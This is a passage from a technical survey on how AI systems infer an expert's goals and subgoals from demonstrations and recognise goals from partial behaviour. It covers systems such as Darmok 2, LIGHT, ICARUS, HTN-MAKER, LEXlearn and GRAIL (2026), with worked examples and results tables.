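The program begins with the last action, lifting B, which achieved the goal because it left A clear. An agent can lift B off A only if B is on A, nothing is on B, and the agent's hand is empty, so the program next explains how each condition was met. B was on A from the start, action 1 removed C from B, and action 2 emptied the hand. The program therefore infers that the expert put C down in order to lift B.

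The goals found by backward reasoning are closer to the expert's motivation than a list of conditions that came true. Action 2 also put C on the table, and if "C is on the table" were on Darmok 2's list of goals, the goal matrix would mark it as achieved. Backward reasoning leaves it out because nothing later in the plan required it.

The program turns each step of the explanation into a general skill by replacing the particular blocks with variables. One skill from this example is roughly "to empty your hand, put down the block you are holding". The program can use this skill with other blocks and for other goals that require an empty hand.

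#### What the method assumes about the expert

Salomaki and colleagues say that the recording should contain only actions that were necessary for the goal. They also assume that the expert acts as soon as possible, so if B had been ready to lift earlier, the expert would have lifted it then. People often break both rules. Someone might pick up a block, change their mind and put it back, and the program would have to assign a purpose to these actions.

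Their tests didn't include such behaviour. In the blocks test, the expert was the group's own problem-solving program. After watching it, the learner acquired exactly the skills that the program had acquired by working out the solutions. This confirms that the method can recover the reasons for an action when the expert reasoned that way. In Depots, a harder domain that involves moving crates by truck and stacking them, the learner produced skills that solved the training problem and similar ones. Salomaki and colleagues described the evidence so far as largely anecdotal.

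Nejati, Langley and Könik (2006) developed the approach into a system called LIGHT in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks by Observation*. *Learning Hierarchical Skills from Problem Solutions Using Means-Ends Analysis* (Li, Stracuzzi and colleagues, 2009) reports that LIGHT solved most problems in both domains. Some of its skills were recursive (they could call themselves), so it could handle problems beyond those it had seen.

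#### Learning from the states alone

LIGHT still needed a list of the expert's actions. Li and colleagues wanted to remove this requirement because a person studying a worked solution sees only how the page changes. They built the method into ICARUS, a cognitive architecture that shares many features with Soar. A tutor shows ICARUS a series of states, then gives it the goal and tells it to learn from the states.

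One of their examples is 35 − 17, worked in columns:

| State | What has changed | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | |
| 2 | The 3 becomes 2 | |
| 3 | The 5 becomes 15 | The top number in the right column is greater than the bottom one |
| 4 | 8 appears under the right column | The right column has an answer |
| 5 | 1 appears under the left column | Both columns have answers |

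ICARUS records when each fact became true and works backwards from the goal of answering every column. To reach that goal, the tutor had to answer the right column and then the left. Answering the right column required its top number to be greater than its bottom number, but at the start the top was 5 and the bottom was 7. The condition became true at state 3, so ICARUS infers that the changes up to that point, which make up borrowing, served to make the top number big enough.

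Li and colleagues gave ICARUS 16 concepts and six basic skills, then showed it four solved subtraction problems. It learned seven skills from the first three problems (45 − 32, 35 − 17 and 805 − 237). It learned nothing from the fourth, 2005 − 237, which involves borrowing across two zeros, because it could already solve that problem.

What it learned from a single example depended on what that example required. After seeing only 45 − 32, it could solve other subtraction problems that didn't require borrowing, including longer ones, but not those that did.

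These results show that a learner can sometimes recover subgoals without labels or a list of actions. But the researchers had given ICARUS the concept of one number being greater than another and the skill of adding ten to a column. ICARUS learned how to combine them, much as Könik and Laird's learner did when they gave it the definition of a shortest path. Subtraction is also unusual in that every step has an agreed reason, which may not be true of a pilot's small adjustments.

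### Defining tasks in advance

*From Task Definitions and Plan Traces to HTN Methods* (Hogg, 2007) describes HTN-MAKER, a program that is given the meaning of each task but not how to carry it out. It learns hierarchical task networks, in which a "method" breaks a task into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. Planners that use such methods can be very fast, but critics pointed out that someone has to write the methods and that they already outline the solution.

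Defining a task takes less work than writing its methods, because the engineer gives only the conditions that must hold before and after the task. When the task is delivering a package, for example, a package and a place must exist beforehand, and the package must be at that place afterward.

HTN-MAKER moves forwards through a plan and checks after each action whether the final conditions of any task are now true. Hogg's example starts with a package in a truck at airport 1, and the package has to get to airport 2. The plan has four actions:

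1. Unload the package from the truck.
2. Load it onto a plane.
3. Fly the plane to airport 2.
4. Unload the package.

After action 1, the package is at airport 1, so by the definition someone has delivered it there. HTN-MAKER learns that to deliver a package from a truck that is already at the destination, you unload the truck. After action 4, the package is at airport 2, and the program learns four more methods, each covering a longer part of the plan:

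- If the package is in a plane at the destination, unload it.
- If it is in a plane somewhere else, fly to the destination, then deliver it.
- If it is at an airport with a plane, load it, then deliver it.
- Otherwise, deliver it to an airport first, then deliver it from there.

The last three methods use the task of delivering a package as one of their own steps, so HTN-MAKER can combine them to handle longer journeys. But this also means a planner could keep delivering the package to one airport after another without end. The number of methods is another problem, because one task and four actions have already produced five, and a planner must consider them all.

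Hogg reported good results for package delivery, but they didn't carry over well to other common test domains, including blocks. The learned methods always produced valid plans, but these were often far from the best. As in the early tests of the other approaches, the expert was a program, in this case a conventional planner.

HTN-MAKER did not infer the planner's intentions. Delivering the package to airport 1 was a real step toward getting it to airport 2, but the program would have learned the same method if someone had unloaded the package by mistake and then put it on the plane to get rid of it.

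### Keeping only the most useful labels

Removing every label may not be the best way to save an expert's time. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Models by Demonstration*, asked which labels were worth the effort. In their system, the expert always groups the actions and gives each group a goal label that names what it achieves, such as "prepare pasta". The expert can then add which steps could happen in a different order, which objects each goal concerns, and which objects were the same only by coincidence.

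Car repair is an example of why the last kind matters. A mechanic who takes an engine out of a car must later put the same engine back. If the mechanic also puts a bolt back in the hole it came from, that is a coincidence, because any bolt of that type would do. A learner can't tell the difference from one demonstration. It would have to see another repair in which the bolts changed places, or the mechanic could tell it.

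Garland and Lesh simulated an expert using two models of tasks that people had written by hand. One covered cooking, with about 10 actions in a typical example. The other covered a program for designing graphical interfaces, with more than 100. They counted how many informative examples the learner needed before it had the correct model:

| Details added to the goal names | Cooking | Interface design |
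|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 8.8 |
| Which steps could change order | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Which matches were coincidences | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Which objects each goal concerns | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| All three | 6.6 | 1.7 |

Naming the objects was the most useful single addition, cutting the number of cooking examples needed by 60%. Könik and Laird's experts also name the object when they label an interval goto_door(door3) instead of "go to a door". Information about the order of steps hardly helped, probably because a learner can pick it up by seeing the steps in a different order once.

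The figures leave out examples that taught the learner nothing new. In the cooking test with no added details, the learner saw an average of 183 of these, because the researchers chose examples at random. Garland and Lesh expected a human expert to choose better. The simulated expert also never made a mistake or forgot a label, so the table shows the value of perfect labels. The ranking is still useful to designers of labelling tools, because it suggests asking "which one?" before "in what order?"

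An expert can also provide labels while working. In *Simultaneous Learning of Hierarchy and Primitives for Complex Robot Tasks*, Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues (2017) had people name each basic step aloud as they demonstrated it to a robot. The robot used the narration to identify where one step ended and the next began, and learned the hierarchy of the task in the same session. Narrating takes less effort than marking intervals on a recording afterwards and avoids some memory problems, but naming a step does not explain why the expert took it.

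### Goals from replays, and contexts from clusters

Large collections of recorded games offer another way to avoid labels. For example, researchers can use replays saved by expert *StarCraft* players as demonstrations, even though the players did not know their games would be used for teaching.

Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2010), in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft*, first built a goal-driven autonomy agent by hand. The agent keeps expectations about the game, and when something unexpected happens, it looks for an explanation and chooses a new goal. For example, if it expects only ground attacks and then sees an enemy building that produces aircraft, it might explain this as a change in the enemy's strategy and adopt the goal of building air defences. The agent won 73% of its games against the built-in opponent and ranked above 48% of the human players on a competitive server.

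Writing these expectations and explanations by hand takes a lot of work. In *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (2012), the same three researchers had their agent learn them, along with the goals, from expert demonstrations. The agent used case-based reasoning, which means finding recorded situations similar to the current one and using what happened in them as a guide. They reported that adding goal-driven autonomy greatly improved the agent's win rate.

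That comparison is between an agent with goal-driven autonomy and one without it, so it shows the value of being able to change goals during a game. It doesn't test whether the goals match what the recorded players had in mind. However, the approach does cover the event that makes a player switch goals, which a plain goal label leaves out. *Integrating Learning in a Multi-Scale Agent*, Weber's dissertation on the finished agent, EISBot, treats choosing goals as one of several abilities a strong player needs. EISBot used separate learning methods to model its opponent.

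#### Contexts without names

Other researchers tried to find the structure in a recording without even a list of goals. In *Discovering Contexts From Observed Human Performance*, Trinh and Gonzalez (2013) used context-based reasoning, in which an agent has different rules for different kinds of situation, such as driving on a motorway or approaching a junction. Engineers normally define these contexts, but Trinh and Gonzalez investigated whether software could discover them from only the time-stamped values in a person's recording.

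Clustering, which groups similar moments, is the natural tool for this. A recording of a driver might contain many moments at around 110 km/h with no junction nearby, and many others at around 20 km/h with a junction 15 metres ahead. A clustering program can separate these without labels such as "motorway driving". An engineer, or another learning program, can then build separate rules for each group. Trinh and Gonzalez did this with the contexts they discovered, and compared the resulting agents with agents based on contexts that people had chosen.

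This method requires less knowledge than the others, but a context is also less informative to a learner than a goal. As with the autopilot in *Learning to Fly*, similar readings can occur under opposite goals, and they will be grouped together unless the recording includes a variable that distinguishes them, such as the rate of climb. One goal can also span several contexts, since someone driving to the airport will pass through city streets, junctions and a motorway. A learner can infer from the groups when the expert's behaviour is likely to change, but not what the expert is trying to achieve.

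### What these systems took from the Michigan work

The papers' citations show how earlier work on goal labels at Michigan influenced some of these systems. In several cases, researchers used that work to identify a problem they then tried to solve.

Garland and Lesh cite van Lent and Laird's 1999 paper, which described learning from marked goal changes, as evidence that an agent can choose its actions with a learned model of a task. They also point out that the paper's method doesn't learn which objects must stay the same from one step to another. They designed their own system to learn this.

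Salomaki and colleagues address the labels more directly. They describe Könik and Laird's system as an exception among cloning methods because it learns a hierarchy, but object that the expert has to mark the start and end of every skill. They instead infer the hierarchy from the final goal and the action models. The next year, Könik co-wrote the paper on LIGHT, which doesn't need experts' labels, with two others. LIGHT's developers therefore had first-hand knowledge of the earlier system, though the shared authorship doesn't show which of LIGHT's ideas came from it.

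In the Darmok 2 paper, Ontañón and colleagues name Könik and Laird's system and the first Darmok as two of the few approaches that learn about a game by observing people, and say that Darmok 2 follows them. Unlike those systems, Darmok 2 uses recordings without labels. Ontañón and colleagues also cite HTN-MAKER and note that Darmok 2 takes the same inputs. The idea of testing a recording for things that have come true therefore has a documented precedent outside the Michigan work.

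HTN-MAKER seems to have been developed independently of KnoMic and of Könik and Laird's work, since Hogg's 2007 paper cites neither. The paper does discuss the Stanford group's earlier work and an interactive system in which users annotate examples. HTN-MAKER comes mainly from planning research, where the expert had usually been a program, so there was nobody to ask for labels.

Laird's group later used explanation too. Mohan and Laird treated learning a new task from a teacher's instructions as explanation-based learning, in which a program uses what it already knows to explain why an example works and then generalises from the explanation. Their robot still got its goals by asking, but it could work out for itself how some of the steps helped achieve them.

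### What came true, and what the expert wanted

Most of these methods rely on checking the state of the world. This can show that something became true after the expert acted, but not that the expert wanted it.

Some goals are met on the way to others. If Darmok 2's list includes "have at least five peasants" and the player is aiming for eight, the test will succeed at the fifth peasant. The program will store a correct plan for getting five, but no record that the player wanted more. An engineer could add a goal for eight, but then both tests would succeed, including in games where the player wanted only five and trained the others to replace losses.

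The goal matrix also misses goals that are true from the beginning. A player may spend half the game protecting the town hall, but if the defence succeeds, "the town hall is standing" is true in every entry. Because it never changes from false to true, Darmok 2 finds no plan for it, however many towers and soldiers the player used.

Pruning doesn't solve either problem. It can show that the player needed a barracks to train an archer, but not whether the player wanted the archer or trained it by pressing the wrong key.

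The Stanford method is less exposed to this because it starts with the expert's real goal and only looks for subgoals that led to it. But someone has to supply that goal, so the expert still provides one label for each recording. The method can also give only reasons connected to the supplied goal. If an expert puts a block on the far side of the table partly to free a hand and partly to keep the block away from a child, the explanation will include only the first reason.

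The first Darmok's designers recognised that this weakness matters most when the aim is to do what the expert wanted. A car that stops two metres from a person at the kerb passes the tests for both "within reach of a passenger" and "giving way to a pedestrian". A goal matrix that lists both goals would mark both as achieved and store the same braking as a plan for each.

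## Recognising a goal from partial behaviour

Darmok 2 could identify a goal only after the player had achieved it. A goal recogniser has to identify the goal from the first part of the behaviour, while there is still time to act on it. For example, a kitchen robot can help cook a meal only if it identifies the meal before the cooking is finished.

Nearly all recognisers choose from a list of candidate goals, so they need to predict what a person with each goal would do. The prediction can come from a store of typical plans, a planning program, or recordings of someone pursuing each goal.

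### Matching actions to a plan library

A plan library describes the ways people or agents usually pursue each goal. Mirsky and colleagues credit the idea to a 1986 paper by Henry Kautz and James Allen, who used cooking as their example. In their library, making a pasta dish consists of making noodles, boiling them and making a sauce. Making spaghetti is one way to make noodles.

Suppose a cook makes spaghetti and then a marinara sauce. The sauce could be for the spaghetti or for a separate dish of chicken marinara. Kautz and Allen's method chooses the explanation with the fewest goals, so it infers a single pasta dish. It doesn't use probabilities, so it can't rank two single dishes by likelihood when both fit what the cook has done.

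In 1990 Marc Vilain pointed out that this kind of matching resembles parsing a sentence. A plan grammar specifies which actions can form a plan, just as an ordinary grammar specifies which words can form a phrase. Vilain didn't build a system, but in 2000 David Pynadath and Michael Wellman used a grammar with probabilities to interpret drivers' choice of lane. A library can also contain plans that don't work. Cristina Conati and colleagues included students' incorrect plans in a 1997 physics tutor so that it could follow a student who was going wrong.

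A recogniser that relies on a plan library can miss a goal when someone performs the right actions in a different order. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) gives an example from the computer game *Minecraft*, in which three pieces of wheat make a loaf of bread. The library's plan is to harvest a piece, gather it from the ground, and do the same twice more. A recogniser called PANDA-Rec accepts a goal only if the observed actions exactly match the start of a plan for it. It therefore recognises the goal of making bread if a player harvests and gathers one piece and then another, but not if the player harvests both pieces before gathering either.

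### Learning a plan grammar from traces

Someone usually has to write the library by hand. Geib and Kantharaju (2018), in *Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition*, had a program learn it from traces instead. They used a type of grammar from linguistics in which each word, or here each action, carries information about what should come before and after it. Their example is a truck delivering a package:

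| Action | What the grammar records about it |
|---|---|
| Load package P | This is the loading of P |
| Drive to place L | This is a delivery of P to L, if P was loaded before and is unloaded after |
| Unload package P | This is the unloading of P |

A delivery consists of loading the truck, driving it and unloading it. The recogniser can identify this goal after observing the first two actions, because only the unloading is missing.

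The learning program, LEXlearn, receives a set of traces, each paired with the goal it achieved. At the start, the grammar treats each action as a separate unit. For each trace, LEXlearn then does the following:

1. It proposes ways in which each action could combine with others in the trace. For driving, it proposes a delivery with loading before and unloading after, a new unnamed unit made of loading and driving, and another made of driving and unloading. These three and the original entry each start with a probability of 0.25.
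2. It parses the trace with the enlarged grammar and discards every reading that doesn't end in the known goal.
3. It adjusts the probabilities according to how often the remaining readings use each entry, and deletes combinations that fall below 0.0625.

A new entry in the grammar can refer to at most two other units. Without this limit, the program could store each trace whole, and the grammar would be a list of memorised plans. With it, the program tends to learn parts that several plans share. For example, from traces of a satellite taking pictures, the program learned that switching on the instrument and turning the satellite belong together. HTN-MAKER, which learns hierarchical task networks, has no efficient way to store such a pair as a separate unit.

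Geib and Kantharaju tested the grammars in five simulated domains. On average, the recogniser needed to observe 57% of a plan to settle on the right goal in the planetary rover domain, and 94% in disaster relief. These figures are high partly because many of the plans were short, so one more action could add 20 percentage points. They also depend on which action carries the goal in the grammar. If unloading carried it in the delivery example, the recogniser could not identify the goal until the end.

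The tests were fairly easy in other ways. In two domains, Geib and Kantharaju copied every trace 50 times before dividing the data, so most of the test plans probably also appeared in the training data. In a domain about moving crates, the program couldn't distinguish the goals until the researchers replaced the single action "drive" with four, one for each combination of starting point and destination. At least three of the five sets of traces came from planning programs.

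### When the recogniser sees less

A planning program's traces are complete, but an onlooker may not see every action. *Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues, 2020) measured how much these gaps affect goal recognition. The observed agent, a program called Alex, played *Minecraft* and chose one of seven foods to obtain. The study compared PANDA-Rec, which had a hand-written library, with AToM, a model of how people reason about other minds by analogy. AToM learned from traces of Alex labelled with the goal. It merged similar traces into general patterns and gave each new trace the goal of the most similar pattern.

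| What the recogniser saw | PANDA-Rec | AToM |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's plan, before Alex acted | 100% | 92% |
| The actions Alex carried out, with their targets | 63% | 90% |
| Only what an onlooker could see, using models built for the fuller record | 30% | 90% |
| Only what an onlooker could see, using models built for that record | 63% | 88% |

PANDA-Rec made no errors when it had access to Alex's plan, partly because Alex had planned with the same library. Real play can differ from the plan. In *Minecraft*, a player who walks past an item picks it up automatically, so a step in the library's plan may never appear. An observer also sees where Alex walks but not which cow Alex is heading for, information that the library's plan for beef required.

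Labelled examples of the agent's behaviour were much more reliable than a hand-written account of how it ought to behave. But AToM needed about 90 examples, all from the agent it would later observe, and someone had to know the goal in each one.

The 2022 evaluation deliberately corrupted the data, either by deleting actions at random or by replacing the objects in them with random ones. It compared PANDA-Rec with Elexir-MCTS and RAGeR. Elexir-MCTS uses a hand-written grammar of the same type as Geib and Kantharaju's. RAGeR applies analogy to the contents of a library, so it needs no training traces. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how often a recogniser is right when it names a goal with the proportion of that goal's cases it finds.

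| Data | PANDA-Rec | Elexir-MCTS | RAGeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Minecraft*, undamaged | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| *Minecraft*, 25% of actions missing | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| *Minecraft*, 75% of actions missing | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| *Minecraft*, 75% of objects replaced | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Disaster relief, undamaged | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Disaster relief, 25% of actions missing | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

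Missing actions barely reduced RAGeR's performance, and in *Minecraft* it even improved slightly, probably because most of the deleted actions were common ones, such as moving, that fit every goal. But it performed poorly on disaster relief even with perfect data, because it keeps only the best match at each step and never revises it. Elexir-MCTS and PANDA-Rec keep several possibilities open, but both reject an action if its object is of the wrong type, so either could fail if a camera misidentifies a cup as a jar.

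### Bayes' rule and imperfect choices

Strict matching fails because it treats one unexpected action as proof that the person has some other goal. Bayes' rule treats it as evidence, which can be weak or strong. If o is the observed behaviour and g is a candidate goal, the rule is:

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / (the sum of the same product over all the candidate goals)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone observes any behaviour. P(o | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if the person has that goal. The division makes the probabilities of the possible goals add up to one.

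The likelihood requires a theory of how people choose actions. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Let C(a) be the cost of the cheapest way to reach the goal that begins with action a. Then:

P(a | g) = exp(−β × C(a)) / (the sum of exp(−β × C) over all the available actions)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best one.

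Suppose a driver is going to either the station or the airport, and goes to the station four days out of five. At a junction, turning left is three minutes quicker for the station and turning right is three minutes quicker for the airport. The driver turns right. If the observer sets β to 1, they expect drivers to take the quicker turn 95% of the time, so the probability of the airport rises from 20% to 83%. If they set β to 0.1, they expect drivers to take the quicker turn only 57% of the time, so the same turn raises the probability of the airport to just 25%.

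### Recognition without a library

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner found a way to estimate the likelihood with an ordinary planning program. An engineer describes the available actions, the starting state and the candidate goals, but doesn't have to describe how people usually pursue those goals. In their 2009 version, a goal remained a candidate if at least one of its optimal plans included the observed actions in the order they were observed, and in 2010 they added probabilities.

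For each goal, the planner finds two plans, the cheapest one that fits the observations and the cheapest one that doesn't. If fitting the observations makes the goal cheaper to reach, the behaviour is evidence for that goal. If someone with the goal would have had to go out of their way to behave like that, it is evidence against it. The likelihood is:

P(o | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost without the observations − cost with them)))

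Suppose there are two goals, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand:

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that fits the observations | 8 | 12 |
| Cheapest plan that doesn't | 10 | 10 |
| Saving from behaving as observed | 2 | −2 |
| Likelihood with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood with β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The two likelihoods happen to add up to one here, so they are also the final probabilities. Goal A has a probability of 0.88 if the observer assumes fairly careful planning (β = 1) and 0.73 if the observer assumes less careful planning (β = 0.5).

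The planner can fill in actions that the observer missed, so the record doesn't have to be complete. The main drawback is computing time. With 20 candidate goals, the planner has to solve 40 problems, and solve them again after each new action.

The method also assumes that the person can still succeed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that the method can't recognise a goal the person has made impossible to reach. If someone wastes the only key to a room, no plan can then get them inside, so the method gives the room a probability of zero, even though they may have used the key because they were trying to get in.

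### People who plan badly

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goal by working out which goal would have led a planner to act as the person did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this with a fallible planner. They assume that people look only a limited distance ahead, set off towards the most promising place they have found, and plan again when they get there or when something unexpected happens. Boltzmann rationality instead assumes that a person knows how good every option is but sometimes makes a mistake when choosing.

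The recogniser keeps a set of hypotheses, ten for each goal in the main tests. Each hypothesis combines a goal with a partial plan, which the software produces by simulating a person who searches for a random, limited time. After each new observation, hypotheses that predicted something else lose weight. The software extends a plan only when the person reaches its end or departs from it, which saves a lot of computing. A goal's probability is its share of the total weight.

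One test domain is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. In one example, the agent picks up a key that suggests it is after the yellow gem, then turns back to fetch a second key, which it needs for the blue one. When the agent turned back, people watching changed their guess to the blue gem, and so did the fallible-planner recogniser. A recogniser that assumed Boltzmann rationality continued to favour yellow. It treated each backward step as a slip, which isn't improbable under that model because a single step adds so little to the path. The fallible-planner model assumes that people follow a plan until it ends, so turning back means that the old plan stopped short of the goal.

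Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at regular intervals in ten such recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed attempts. The people's average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the recogniser's, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann version. This was a pilot study with very few participants, and the people and the recogniser could agree but both be wrong about the goal.

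They tested accuracy separately, partly on data from five people who each produced 30 recordings. After three-quarters of a recording, the recogniser's first choice was correct 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Both results are well above chance, even though the software had no information about how these particular people planned.

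The fallible-planner recogniser's advantage over the Boltzmann version was less clear on recordings made by programs. One form of the Boltzmann recogniser had to work out the best action throughout the maze, failed to finish, and did no better than guessing. A second form was given the recordings in advance so that it could limit its calculations to the relevant parts, which would be impossible in practice. By the three-quarter point, this second form chose the right goal slightly more often than the fallible-planner recogniser (80% against 74% in the maze). The better model of people seems to matter most when the behaviour contains mistakes, and otherwise the main benefit seems to be speed.

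### Adding what people say

People often talk while they act, and a request can reveal a goal much earlier than movement does. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added a human character and a robot helper to the maze, who together retrieve one of four gems. In one scenario, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is nearer a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearer a blue door. The human asks the robot, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

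The request doesn't name a gem, but it makes two of them unlikely. Nobody needs a door opened to reach the green gem, and someone who wanted the red one would have asked for the red door. The recogniser uses Bayes' rule to multiply the prior for each gem by the likelihood of the request and of each action. It calculates the likelihood of each action by assuming Boltzmann rationality. For the request, it finds the best joint plan for each gem and selects the steps the robot would have to perform, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely someone would be to use those words to ask for those steps.

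Ying and colleagues showed 20 animated scenarios to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The correlation between the model's inferences and people's average judgements was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. In the blue-door scenario, people who saw only the actions still considered the green gem possible after 20 steps, and their judgements didn't match the other group's until the robot had unlocked the door at step 30.

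The researchers wrote the instructions and produced the actions with a planner and some manual editing, so this again tests agreement with human observers. They also set the rationality parameter to the value that best matched people's answers. The example still shows how asking and inferring can work together, because the request gives the observer a subgoal, much as an expert's label would, and the observer infers the rest.

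### Was it the aim or just in the way?

Even a complete recording can leave the goal unclear, as it did when Darmok 2 stored every condition that came true. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with videos of people in a mock kitchen. In one example, a person moves a box of crackers into the storage area and then a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the crackers in storage, or may just have needed them out of the bowl's way.

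Huang and colleagues used the path of the box to judge each explanation. For each one, their system estimates the shortest path that would have been enough and compares it with the path the person took plus any distance still to go. The score is exp(best cost − actual cost), the same form Hanna and colleagues used for the stationary car.

Suppose moving the box 20 cm would have cleared the way to the bowl, but the person carries it 50 cm, straight to the nearest part of the storage area. Storage is the better explanation, because 30 cm of that movement was unnecessary for clearing the way. Now suppose the nearest corner of the storage area is only 15 cm away, but a box there would still block the bowl. The person moves the box 30 cm, to the closest place where it doesn't block the bowl. That place is also in the storage area, but clearing the way is now the better explanation, because storage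 alone would have taken only 15 cm.

The researchers gave the demonstrators their goals, so they knew the right answers. There were 24 tasks and 96 videos. They counted a result as a success only if the system found exactly the right set of conditions:

| Method | Exactly right | F1 for the object in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everything true at the end as the goal | 0% | 0.53 |
| Treat every condition the person brought about as the goal | 24% | 0.57 |
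| Best earlier method, which learns from statistics of past goals | 26% | 0.54 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 47% | 0.76 |

The first row is strong evidence against treating the final state of a demonstration as its goal, at least in a room full of objects. Huang and colleagues' method still got more than half of the videos wrong. It also relies on the demonstrator trying to make the goal clear, so a cook at home who absent-mindedly puts the crackers down 50 cm away, when 20 cm would have been enough, could easily mislead it.

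Huang and colleagues then gave one of the inferred goals to a robot in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a box of sugar out of the way before cooking. The robot's kitchen had a box of sugar too, but it wasn't blocking anything, so the robot left it alone and cooked the food.

### GRAIL (2026): one imitator for each goal

Most of these methods, though not AToM or LEXlearn, assume in advance how people with a certain goal behave. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) instead learns this from demonstrations. It shares only its name with the GRAIL of the 1990s.

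They give the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Going north and then east to the store takes as long as going east and then north, but on trips to the store this person always goes north first, to walk through a park. One morning they set off east. A recogniser that uses only the distances would rate the store and the workplace equally likely, but a neighbour who knew about this habit would guess the workplace.

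GRAIL (2026) learns such habits in advance. It needs a set of demonstrations for each candidate goal, and trains a separate policy on each set. When new behaviour arrives, it asks what each policy would have done in the same situations, and picks the goal whose policy comes closest. The score for goal g over T observed steps is:

score(g) = −(1/T) × the sum of (action predicted by policy g − observed action)²

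Suppose a robot arm's first two movements are 0.5 and 0.4. If the policy for goal A predicts 0.5 and 0.5, its errors are 0 and 0.1, and its score is −0.005. If the policy for goal B predicts 0.1 and 0.2, its score is −0.1, so the recogniser chooses A. The recogniser is fast because it needs no planning at this stage. But the score isn't a probability, so it doesn't show how confident to be in the choice, and it doesn't account for how common each goal is.

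Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. The simplest was behavioural cloning. The second, GAIL, trains a policy against another network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The third, AIRL, is similar but also infers a reward function.

#### Results

In the main tests, an agent moved around a small grid towards one of two, four or six goals. There were ten demonstrations per goal, seven for training and three for testing. The comparison method, GRAQL, learns by trial and error how to reach each goal efficiently, and never sees the demonstrations. The imperfect demonstrations followed the same routes as the optimal ones, but with pointless turns on the spot before the moves. These are the F1 scores for the smallest and largest sets of goals:

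| Demonstrations | Goals | Share of route seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| With pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| With pointless turns | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
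| With pointless turns | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| With pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

When the agent behaved optimally, cloning did worse than GRAQL in all nine combinations of goals and share of behaviour seen. That makes sense, because GRAQL's assumption was correct and cloning had only seven examples to learn from. When the agent made the pointless turns, cloning did better than GRAQL in seven of the nine combinations. The scores varied a lot between runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

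The biggest difference between GRAIL (2026) and GRAQL came from a version of the park example. The agent always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. After seeing 20% to 40% of the route, all three versions of GRAIL were right every time, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing. This confirms that GRAIL can use a habit that a method assuming efficient behaviour would miss. The test was about as easy as it could be, though, because the agent's first move revealed the goal.

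In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for one of four targets, the recognisers saw only the first 2% of each movement. When the researchers added random noise to the movements, cloning did best at every noise level, beating a recogniser trained by trial and error by up to about 0.4. Without noise, all three versions beat that recogniser according to the results section, but according to the introduction they matched it or did slightly worse.

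The demonstrations came from grid routes the researchers made by hand and a trained program that moved the arm, not from people. The researchers designed the method for human habits, but those have exceptions. Someone who usually walks through the park may avoid it in the rain, and seven demonstrations might not include a wet day. Elhadad and colleagues contrast their approach, which learns an agent's behaviour from earlier encounters, with models of limited planning such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues', which build the expected behaviour. GRAIL (2026) therefore needs earlier encounters with each person, while a recogniser with a general model of planning can be used on a stranger.

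### What recognition took from labelled traces

GRAIL (2026), AToM and LEXlearn learn from traces that are each labelled with a single goal. These labels are much coarser than those Könik and Laird used, because they don't mark subgoals or when the expert moved from one to the next. LEXlearn has to find the structure inside each trace by itself.

The clearest documented influence on Elhadad and colleagues is behavioural cloning, which they use as one of their three training methods. They cite Bain and Sammut's framework paper for it, which also describes GRAIL (1990s). Behavioural cloning is a technique for copying actions, and they used it to identify goals.

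The link to the Michigan work on goal labels is weaker. Geib and Kantharaju cite the paper on LIGHT, which Könik co-wrote, as an example of learning plan structures from expert traces, but they don't cite KnoMic or Könik and Laird's own system. They say that LIGHT learned from changes in the state of the world, whereas LEXlearn looks for frequent sequences of actions. Their method comes from research on language, where programs had learned grammars from sentences paired with their meanings. They replaced the sentence with a trace and the meaning with a goal, so their goal labels have a documented source outside the work on experts.

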